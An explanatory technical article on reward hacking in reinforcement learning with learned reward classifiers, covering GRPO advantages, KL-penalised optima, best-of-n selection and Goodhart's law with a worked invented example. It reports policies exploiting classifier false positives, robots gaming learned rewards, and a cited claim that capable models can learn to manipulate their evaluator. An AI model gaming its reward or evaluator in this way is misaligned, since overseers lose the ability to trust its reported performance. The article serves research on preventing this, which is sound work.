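# Learned classifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning, and how policies exploit their errors

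## What does it mean to train a system against a learned classifier?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output or takes an action, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. No comparable rules determine whether an answer is helpful, a cable is threaded properly through a clip, or an article is worth ten minutes of a reader's time. For tasks like these, engineers often train a second model, called a classifier, on labelled examples to tell good outputs from bad, and use its score as the reward.

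The system being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over outputs, so the same request can produce different answers, and training changes how likely each answer is. The reward classifier is the model that scores these outputs. Its score stands in for the gold label, the judgement that a careful human, a simulator or an exact check would give. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives because the policy trains on the classifier's score instead of the gold label, which is what the people who set up the training care about.

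### The procedure

Stanford CS 224R's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a university lecture, illustrates the method with a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. With the training loop written out, the steps are these:

1. Collect examples and label them. Pictures of the pencil case behind the notebook get the label 1, and pictures of other arrangements get the label 0.
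2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the picture.
3. Let the policy produce outputs, in this case attempts at the task.
4. Score each output with the classifier.
5. Adjust the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, then return to step 3.

In step 2 the classifier computes a number z for each output and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where the label y is 1 for a good example and 0 for a bad one. The loss is close to zero when p is near y, and it grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label. *Cooper* (2025) builds this kind of classifier from a language model. It replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then trains the model on questions, reference answers and candidate answers labeled correct or incorrect.

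Many reward models for language models learn from comparisons instead. People see two answers and pick the better one, and the model learns a score r such that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)). This is still classification, but of pairs rather than single outputs. The scores have no natural zero because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged.

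In the simplest arrangement, steps 1 and 2 happen once and the classifier then stays fixed. Others retrain it on the policy's outputs.

### Why use a learned judge

People can't label every output of a long training run, which Lambert says involves "often thousands or millions of batches". A modest run of 1,000 batches, each with 64 requests and eight answers per request, produces 512,000 outputs. At a minute per output, one person would need more than four working years to label them. The run would also have to pause for labels after each batch, because the scores from one batch change the policy that generates the next. A classifier trained on a small number of human judgements can score the outputs throughout the run instead. In 2017 work cited by Stanford CS 224R, Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from 900 human comparisons.

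Some tasks allow alternatives to a learned classifier. If a program can check the answer exactly, as with many mathematics problems, the check itself can serve as the reward. If people can demonstrate the task, the policy can copy them, though copying gives it no way to weigh outcomes. The Stanford lecture reports a robot experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2023), who collected 50 demonstrations and used the final moments as examples of success to train a classifier. A policy that imitated the demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time, against 62% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward. This is only one system, and the lecture adds that the classifier needed regularising (restraining a model so that it doesn't fit its training examples too closely), but the improvement over copying shows why the method attracts people.

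### Where it is in use

Robotics needs learned classifiers because camera images don't come labeled as success or failure. In *SERL* (2024), Luo, Hu and colleagues present a software package for training physical robots and note that a robot usually needs a perception system to determine whether it has finished a task. The package accepts hand-written rewards when the gripper's position is enough to determine success, as in fitting a component into a circuit board. For most other tasks, it offers a classifier that takes the image and returns the probability of success.

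More recent work skips the task-specific labelled examples of step 1 and relies on a general model's earlier training instead. *TOPReward* (2026) gives a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, a video of the robot and a statement that the video completes a given instruction. The reward is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True".

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which a Stanford CS 224R lecture traces to Bai and colleagues (2022), replaces human labels with a language model's answers to questions such as which of two responses is less harmful. According to the lecture, this should work because critique is easier than generation.

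In recommendation and content generation, the reward would come from a model of how users respond. The lecture's example of reinforcement learning in this setting is a 2022 LinkedIn system that decides which notifications to send, measured by weekly active users, notification volume and click-through rate. That system learned from records of past behaviour and did not use a classifier as its reward. But records cover only what users have already seen. To score a new headline before anyone has read it, a designer needs a model that predicts the response, and a policy trained on those predictions is in the same position as the robot.

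### Three things called a critic

The word "critic" causes confusion in this field, because researchers use it for three different models.

In most of reinforcement learning, a critic is a value function, a model that predicts how much reward is still to come from the present situation, such as a half-written answer. It learns to predict a reward that is defined elsewhere, and its predictions make the training signal less noisy. Luo and colleagues' robots can have both a critic in this sense and a reward classifier, in which case the critic learns to predict the classifier's scores, including its errors.

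The critic in a generative adversarial network is a discriminator that learns to separate real samples from generated ones, while a generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The labels record where each sample came from, which doesn't directly measure its quality. Some robot-training methods use a similar arrangement, adding whatever the policy produces to the classifier's negative examples.

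A reward classifier is a critic in the everyday sense, because it scores how good an output is. *OR Else* (2026) uses "critic" to mean the value function, so it can correctly describe a popular training method as removing the critic even when a reward model still supplies every score.

### A running example

In this example, a system chooses one short article for a reader. Its reward comes from a classifier trained to recognise articles useful to the reader. The gold label is the verdict of a careful person who knows what the reader needs. All the numbers are invented.

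Before training, 10% of the articles the policy chooses are useful, 89.9% are ordinary poor ones and 0.1% are loophole articles. Loophole articles are of a recognisable kind that is bad by the gold label but that the classifier tends to accept. For example, they might promise practical steps in every heading but contain none. The classifier scores useful articles 0.90, ordinary poor ones 0.02 and loophole articles 1.00.

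Suppose the classifier accepts any article that scores above 0.5. It then accepts every useful article and rejects every poor one except the loophole articles, which makes it 99.9% accurate. Its mistakes are all false positives (bad outputs it accepts), with no false negatives (good outputs it rejects). In training, a false positive rewards a bad output, while a false negative withholds reward from a good one.

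The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the classifier accepts, and it depends on which bad outputs one counts. The rate is about 0.11% over all the bad articles, zero for ordinary poor articles, and 100% for loophole articles.

### From score to update

Most current methods for language models adjust the policy by a policy gradient. In the form that Lambert gives, with the notation slightly changed, the update is

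$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the request, y is the output, θ is the policy's weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that output. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The advantage A measures how much better y scored than some baseline. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the size of A determines how strongly. The formula doesn't include the gold label, so any error the classifier makes in scoring y carries over into A.

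The baseline is typically an average of rewards or a value function's forecast. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, does without the value function. The policy produces a group of G outputs for the same request, and each output's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

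GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the policy, and its standard form adds a KL penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting policy.

In the running example, suppose the policy picks eight articles for one reader, one useful and seven ordinary poor. The mean score is 0.13. The useful article gets an advantage of 2.65 and each poor one gets −0.38, so the update correctly favours the useful article. If all eight are ordinary poor articles, which happens in about 43% of groups at the start, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If a loophole article replaces the useful one in the first group, its advantage is also 2.65, because when a group has only two distinct scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them.

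That division is disputed. It gives extra weight to requests where nearly all the answers score alike. With rewards of 0 or 1, a single accepted answer out of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas four accepted answers get 1 each. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to drop the division for this reason, but also notes a drawback of dropping it, since a lone success on a hard request may be the most instructive answer in the batch. This is a good argument for keeping the division when an exact check supplies the reward, as in the setting that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. The argument is weaker with a learned classifier, because a lone accepted answer may just as well be the classifier's mistake, and the formula gives it the same advantage as a real success.

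### The form of the reward

The table lists the usual ways to turn the classifier's probability p into a reward, and the reward each gives in the running example. All logarithms are natural.

| Reward | Range | Useful (p = 0.90) | Ordinary poor (p = 0.02) | Loophole (p = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, cut-off at 0.5 | two values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| log p | at most 0, no lower limit | −0.11 | −3.91 | 0 |
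| log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | no limit either way | 2.20 | −3.89 | no finite value; 9.21 if p is 0.9999 |

The 0-or-1 reward is the crudest, since it cannot separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *BOW* (2025) argues on these grounds for a graded score between 0 and 1 when the task is to reason towards a missing word. But low graded scores are all close to zero, so they barely differ from each other. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that a reward equal to a probability produces no learning if that probability starts almost at zero. That probability is the policy's own chance of giving the reference answer, not a classifier's score, but the arithmetic is similar. Taking the logarithm spreads out the low values, and both the robot classifier of Luo and colleagues and *TOPReward* use log p.

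The log-odds is the raw number z that the classifier converts into a probability. Small changes in probability near 0 or 1 correspond to large changes in z. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds about as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99, so a policy can keep gaining reward long after the probability is close to 1. Reward models trained on comparisons also produce unbounded scores.

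The form of the reward affects how strongly a loophole is reinforced relative to honest work. Suppose a group of eight articles contains one loophole article, one useful article and six ordinary poor ones, and the loophole article's probability is set at 0.9999 so that every form of the reward is finite. Under the 0-or-1 reward, the loophole and useful articles both get an advantage of 1.73. Under log p, the loophole article gets 1.76 and the useful one 1.70, and under p they get 1.85 and 1.60. Under the log-odds they get 2.37 and 0.82, so the update pushes nearly three times as hard towards the loophole article as towards the useful one.

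## How can a rare classifier error come to supply most of the reward?

The classifier in the running example misjudges one in a thousand of the articles that the starting policy chooses. Under that policy, loophole articles account for less than 1% of the total reward and useful articles for 83%. But the error rate depends on which articles the policy chooses. Optimisation shifts the choice towards high-scoring articles, and in this example the classifier misjudges all the highest-scoring ones.

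### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to optimise against a classifier is best-of-n selection, which requires no training. The policy generates n candidate articles, the classifier scores them, and the system shows the reader the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

Any loophole article outscores any useful article, which outscores any ordinary poor one. The reader therefore gets a useful article when the candidates include at least one useful article and no loophole article. The chance that n candidates include no loophole article is 0.999^n. In some of those cases every candidate is an ordinary poor article, which has probability 0.899^n, so

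$$P(\text{useful}) = 0.999^n - 0.899^n$$

For n = 10 this gives 0.990 − 0.345 = 0.645. For n = 1,000 the second term is almost zero and the first falls to 0.368.

| n | Useful | Ordinary poor | Loophole | Mean score | Loophole articles' share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 1.0% | 0.60 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 90% | under 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.91 | 10% |
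| 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 0.96 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0% | 99.3% | 1.00 | 99% |

With few candidates, the main risk is that none of them is useful, and adding more quickly reduces that risk. The useful share peaks at about 95% with 44 candidates. After that, extra candidates mainly raise the chance of drawing a loophole article, and beyond about 2,300 candidates the reader would do better with an article picked at random. The mean score rises throughout because adding candidates can never lower the highest score, so an engineer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

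Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that it reweights each output by a power of its rank, the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher. If the classifier gave loophole articles 0.901 instead of 1.00, the system would choose the same articles.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

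Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and there the gaps matter. With nothing to hold it back, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on whatever scores highest, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. They add that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, although the policy would then repeat a good output. To preserve the variety of the starting policy, engineers subtract a KL penalty and maximise

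$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and r(y) is the reward for output y. The notation omits the request x for brevity. The KL term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours outputs that π₀ rarely produces.

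This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J(π) leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories, the sequences of steps an agent takes.

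The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1, the multipliers are about 8,103 for useful articles, 22,026 for loophole articles and 1.22 for ordinary poor ones. Multiplying these by the starting shares of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899 gives about 810, 22 and 1.1, so useful articles make up 97% of the optimal policy's output.

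| β | Useful | Ordinary poor | Loophole | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 21% | 79% | 0.2% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0% | 99.5% | 1.00 |

### Where the loophole overtakes

Dividing the optimum's probability for loophole articles (L) by its probability for useful ones (U) cancels Z. Loophole articles are the more common of the two when

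$$\frac{r_L - r_U}{\beta} > \log \frac{\pi_0(U)}{\pi_0(L)}$$

The left side is the loophole's score advantage divided by β. The right side is the log of the initial ratio of useful articles to loophole articles. In the example, the advantage is 0.10 and useful articles start out 100 times as common, so the two sides are equal at β = 0.10/log 100, or about 0.022.

Rarity enters as a logarithm because of the KL penalty. A policy that produced only useful articles would have a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30, from the starting policy, and one that produced only loophole articles would have a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.91. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward by 0.10 and the penalty by 4.61β. At β = 0.1 the added penalty is larger than the added reward, but at β = 0.01 it is less than half the added reward.

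Below a β of about 0.015, the optimal policy chooses useful articles less often than the untrained policy did. Shapira and colleagues describe the same reversal in general terms in their analysis of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to endorse a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, a bad behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the alternative. Under strong optimisation, it becomes more common if its average of exp(r/β) is higher, and a few very high scores can dominate that average. Poor articles in the example average only 0.02, so weak optimisation reduces their share. As β shrinks, the one poor article in 900 that scores 1.00 comes to determine the group's average of exp(r/β).

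The form of the reward also affects the largest share of useful articles that training can reach. With the best choice of β, that share is 97% if the reward is the probability p and 99% if it is log p. If the reward is the log-odds, and the loophole's probability is again 0.9999, the share is at most 57%. The log-odds creates a wider gap in reward between loophole and useful articles than between useful and ordinary poor ones, so optimisation strong enough to remove the poor articles already favours the loophole.

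### When the loophole only ties with good work

A reward of 0 or 1 gives every accepted article the same score, whether or not it deserved acceptance. Articles that exploit the loophole therefore have no advantage over useful ones and never overtake them. The ratio of useful to loophole articles stays at its initial 100 to 1 however hard the system optimises, and their shares approach 99% and 1%.

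Sampling until the classifier accepts something leads to the same limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives cap the accuracy of this procedure however much compute is used, because trying again doesn't make the next acceptance more reliable. The cap depends on how often the policy writes useful articles. If useful articles were as rare as loophole ones, at one in a thousand each, only half the accepted articles would be useful.

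An average success rate can hide requests for which the policy never finds a useful article. Suppose the starting policy finds useful articles 20% of the time for half the readers and never for the other half, for an average of 10%. For the second half, the classifier accepts only loophole articles, so these supply all the reward from accepted articles even though they score no higher than useful ones. More attempts for these readers then replace articles that the classifier rejects with loophole articles that it accepts. This may help explain why Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they penalized false positives.

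But classifier errors do not always reverse progress. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic scoring of solutions with manual checks. Accuracy generally rose with the number of candidate solutions by both measures, though a gap between them persisted. False positives were more frequent on harder benchmarks. One would expect this pattern if flawed solutions scored about as well as sound ones, but not higher.

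### What exploitation requires

Exploitation is a rise during training in the share of outputs that the classifier accepts but the gold label rejects. It depends on the policy as well as the classifier, because the policy must be able to produce the outputs that the classifier wrongly accepts. The optimum multiplies starting probabilities, so an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Similarly, in Shapira and colleagues' account, optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one.

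The classifier must also score the loophole above the outputs it displaces, which need not be the good ones. Early in training, the policy mostly shifts away from ordinary poor articles, which score 0.02, so useful and loophole articles can both become more common. At β = 0.1, 97% of articles are useful, but the loophole share is still 26 times its starting value.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this combination when they trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Their reward model gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Although successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, training increased both, raising the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When they instead used the simulator's own record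 of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures showed no clear change.

Finally, optimisation has to go far enough. A little pressure may be enough to make the loophole grow, but the pressure must pass the crossover before the loophole displaces good work. In a more restricted version of the robot experiments, Luo, Xu and colleagues let the policy choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that determine the robot's movements. Across 26 settings, the shares of wrong-object failures predicted by the exponential formula had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the shares after training. In two runs on the drawer task, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences and success fell, as the formula predicts. However, they set β in each comparison to match the reward gain that training had reached, so the comparison is more a test of which outcomes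 grow than of how far a run will go.

### No knowledge of the classifier is necessary

A policy can exploit a classifier's errors without having learned how to fool it. In best-of-n selection, the policy's probabilities never change, but selecting the highest-scoring of 5,000 candidates is enough to make nearly every article the reader sees a loophole article.

Policy-gradient training adds no representation of the classifier either. If a loophole article appears by chance and scores well, the policy becomes more likely to produce similar articles, so the next batch tends to contain more of them. The policy doesn't need to represent the classifier, or a careful reader's disagreement with it, for this to happen.

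Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that capable models can learn to treat the evaluator as distinct from the task, and to manipulate it. Exploitation alone is weak evidence that a policy has learned this, because training selects for rewarded behavior whether or not the policy understands the evaluator.

### Varieties of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The distinctions matter here because optimisation affects random and systematic errors very differently.

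Their *regressional* variety is selection for noise. Suppose the score S is the true quality Q plus an independent random error E. High-scoring outputs then tend to have both high quality and lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality at a given score when both parts follow a normal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + (s - \mathbb{E}[S]) \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

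If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. When both have mean zero and variance one, the best-scoring of ten candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The score overstates the quality, but choosing the candidate with the higher score is still the right decision. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this overstatement as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

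Random errors also give a policy little to learn from. If the classifier overrates articles that have nothing in common, reinforcing one of them doesn't make the others more likely. A loophole applies to a recognisable kind of article, so reinforcing one example can make the whole kind more common.

In the *extremal* variety, selection moves towards outputs for which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The classifier may have learned an approximate rule whose errors are too small to notice among typical outputs, or the relationship itself may change outside the familiar range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to give longer answers higher scores from data in which they are better, and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares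 the difference between the regressional and extremal varieties to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

Gao and colleagues found that true quality first rose and then fell as they optimised against a reward model. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variety, since noise of the kind in the formula could not produce it. Noise with a different distribution could still be harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call the law weak when excessive optimisation is merely useless and strong when it does harm, and find that long tails make harm more likely. The running example resembles the long-tailed case, because the classifier's errors are small for nearly every article and as large as possible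 for one in a thousand.

*Causal* Goodhart effects come from changing a feature that used to accompany quality. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. A system that only chooses among existing articles can't make such changes, but one that writes its own can, for example, add headings for practical steps without including the steps.

The *adversarial* variety requires an agent that has its own goals and responds to the measure. Gao and colleagues did not expect it in their 2022 experiments because they thought their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned that more capable models might break the trends they had measured. Manheim and Garrabrant also count cases as adversarial when an incentive makes the measure an agent's goal, and one could describe reinforcement learning that way. Their regressional and extremal varieties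 require only selection pressure, which is enough to explain everything in the running example.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

The exponential formula gives the optimal policy, but a training run may stop well short of it. In an idealised run, each update multiplies every article's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After k updates the total multiplier is exp(kr), which gives the KL optimum for β = 1/k. In the running example, 97% of articles are useful after ten updates, 40% after fifty and 0.5% after a hundred. Such a run has no penalty but reaches good policies before bad ones, so stopping early can have the same effect as a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments, though they cautioned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

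Korbak and colleagues distinguish setting the wrong target from failing to reach the target. When the classifier is flawed, the second failure can partly offset the first. At β = 0.01 the target policy is almost entirely loophole articles, so an algorithm that never got near it could leave readers better off than one that reached it.

A run may also never encounter the loophole. With batches of 512 articles, the starting policy of the running example chooses a loophole article about once every two batches. If such articles were one in a million, a run of 1,000 batches would have a 60% chance of containing none, assuming that training didn't change their frequency. The optimum is far less sensitive to rarity. Making the loophole a thousand times rarer moves the crossover only from β = 0.022 to β = 0.009, because the formula uses the logarithm of the loophole's frequency. Lyu, Zhao and Qin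 (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, saw no exploitation within 300 training steps when they planted no loophole patterns in the starting policy, even without a KL penalty.

Some departures from the optimum under a KL penalty speed up exploitation. For example, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. When one loophole article scores slightly higher than seven useful ones, GRPO therefore pushes the policy towards the loophole as hard as if the useful articles had scored zero. The optimum under a KL penalty, by contrast, depends on the size of the gap between the scores.

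The formula also treats every output separately, while a neural network shares its weights across all of them. Reinforcing one kind of loophole article can make related kinds more likely, including some that the starting policy almost never chose. Luo, Xu and colleagues call the formula a first-order description of full fine-tuning because training also creates new behaviour in this way.

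## Why is the classifier wrong about what the policy produces?

Engineers usually test a classifier on labelled examples held out from its training. These come from the same source as the training examples, so the test estimates the classifier's accuracy on further outputs from that source. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which changes the outputs the classifier has to judge.

### How far the error rate can move

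Let e(y) be 1 if the classifier misjudges output y and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the held-out examples come from the starting policy π₀. The error rate under a later policy π is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) \;=\; \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,e(y) \;\le\; M \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e(y), \qquad M = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first step multiplies and divides by π₀(y), and the second replaces every ratio with the largest one, M. The new error rate is therefore at most M times the old one. If the old rate is 0.1% and M is 1,000, the bound is 100%. In the running example, a policy that produces only loophole articles reaches this bound, because it raises their share from 0.1% to 100%.

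Best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times as likely, so it can raise an error rate of 0.1% to at most n times 0.1%. With 10 candidates, the limit is 1% and the actual error rate is 1.0%. With 100, the limit is 10% and the actual rate is 9.5%. With 1,000, the limit is 100% and the actual rate is 63%. These limits are worst cases, and training that moved away from the misjudged outputs would lower the error rate.

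The bound gives no protection against outputs that the held-out source never produces, since the ratio for those is infinite. Engineers also need to know the old error rate to use the bound. A test set of 1,000 articles from the starting policy would contain no loophole article 37% of the time, and the classifier would then score perfectly. Even a perfect score on 1,000 examples only rules out, with 95% confidence, error rates above about 0.3%, and a ratio of 333 would be enough to turn 0.3% into 100%.

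### Regions without labels

Labeling takes effort, so labels often cover only a fraction of the situations that a robot can reach. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe how a reward model can vastly overestimate the reward in the others, and call the results "reward delusions". Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, write that the choice of negative examples strongly affects how much a policy exploits the classifier. They think only negatives that cover the entire state space would prevent exploitation altogether. Such coverage is very hard to achieve when the states are camera images.

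A classifier can be extremely confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Suppose a simple classifier counts the headings in an article that promise practical steps. In the training data, useful articles have about five such headings and poor ones about one, and the classifier learns the logit z = 2(k − 3), where k is the count. It gives an article with one heading a 0.02 probability of being useful, and an article with five a probability of 0.98. For an article with twenty headings, z is 34 and the probability differs from 1 only in the fifteenth decimal place, although no training example had more than a handful. The logit keeps rising linearly with k beyond the range of the training data, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't penalise this because it is computed only on the training examples.

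### Features that accompanied the good label

Useful articles in the training data happened to have headings, and nothing in that data distinguished the headings from what made the articles useful, so the classifier learned to treat headings as a sign of usefulness. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this mistake reward confusion. Held-out examples can't reveal it if the misleading feature accompanies the good label there too.

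Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much damage this does. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, then learned a reward from those comparisons. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
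|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter succeeded far more often. The low success rates therefore cannot be explained by the training algorithm failing to optimise the learned reward.

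In the feeding task, nearly all the example runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth shrank towards zero as a run got better. The learned reward kept rising as the distance went negative, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, even though the learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach on the held-out data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features, such as joint angles, from the reward model's input, the robot succeeded at reaching much more often. Across their experiments, held-out accuracy was a poor guide to how good the resulting policy was, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

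### Inputs optimised for acceptance

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is an early demonstration of how far optimisation can push a classifier's scores. The researchers took networks that recognised handwritten digits or photographed objects and searched for images that the networks would label with high confidence. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters an image at random and keeps the new version if it scores higher for some class than any earlier image. One version of the algorithm altered individual pixels, and the other altered a small network that draws regular patterns. Both used only the classifier's scores, which are also all that a policy gets from its reward classifier.

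The digit network had an error rate of 0.94% on ordinary digits. Within 50 generations, each run of the pixel search had found, for every digit, unrecognisable images that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The object network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of the pixel search, the median confidence across classes was only 21.6%, though 45 classes had reached 99%. The pattern search reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to the network's confidence on real photographs. Many of these images contained a fragment of the object the network identified, such as a baseball's red stitching on a white background.

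Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation, as in the heading example, is that a classifier of this kind divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region it gives to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. A search for high scores can end up deep inside that region and far from any real example. Networks also shared some of these errors. When the researchers evolved images against one object-recognition network, a second network with a different design gave about a fifth of the images the same label.

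These networks are more than a decade old, and the search could produce any image, whereas a policy starts from fairly sensible outputs. Newer models have errors of the same kind. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a language reward model's own scores to guide a search for bad responses that it rates highly. For one request, which asked for ways to steal personal data, the answer labelled as preferred scored 3.4, and the search found a bad answer that scored 6.0. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), reward models built on vision-language models gave high rewards even after the researchers had manipulated the pairing of behaviour and instruction. These deliberate tests show that the errors exist, but an ordinary training run might never encounter them.

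### Errors in the familiar range

Some exploited errors occur on familiar behavior. The starting policy already chose loophole articles in the running example, and already tried the wrong drawer in the robot experiment by Luo, Xu and colleagues. An overall error rate can hide such errors, and more labels from unexplored regions wouldn't fix them. Separate error rates for each kind of failure would reveal them, but only if someone had thought to separate the right kind.

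### Why false positives do more damage

If a classifier wrongly accepts some kind of output, training makes that kind more common, and each new sample of it earns an undeserved reward. If the classifier wrongly rejects a kind, training makes that kind rarer, so the error affects fewer samples as training goes on, and the policy can still learn the task as long as the classifier accepts some other good outputs.

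False negatives still harm training. Suppose a group of eight articles contains two useful ones, and the classifier, which gives a reward of 0 or 1, wrongly rejects one of them. GRPO then pushes the policy away from the rejected article as hard as from each of the six poor ones. If the rejected article had been the only useful one, the policy would have learned nothing from the group. *TinyV* (2025) proves that false negatives reduce how much a policy learns at each step of GRPO, assuming that training on correct rewards would have raised the policy's success rate.

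Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared false positives with false negatives by training a simulated robot arm to reach a target while randomly flipping some of its rewards. The arm learned the task even when they withheld a very large share of the deserved rewards, but its performance fell sharply as they added undeserved ones. Part of this gap may arise because success is rare. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a false-positive rate of 10% rewards about ten failures for every success, while a false-negative rate of 10% leaves only one success in ten unrewarded. Random flips create no loophole, because reaching the target still earns the highest reward on average. The experiment therefore shows that undeserved rewards can make deserved ones hard to learn from, which is a different problem from a policy settling on a loophole.

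Other evidence supports this. In experiments with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* found that an agent learned more slowly with a reward model that gave false positives than with no reward for following instructions. Singh and colleagues tried different ways of choosing which of a robot's states a person should label during training. Labelling the states that the classifier scored highest worked best, since a state can be a false positive only if the classifier accepts it. Labelling the states it was least sure about didn't work very well.

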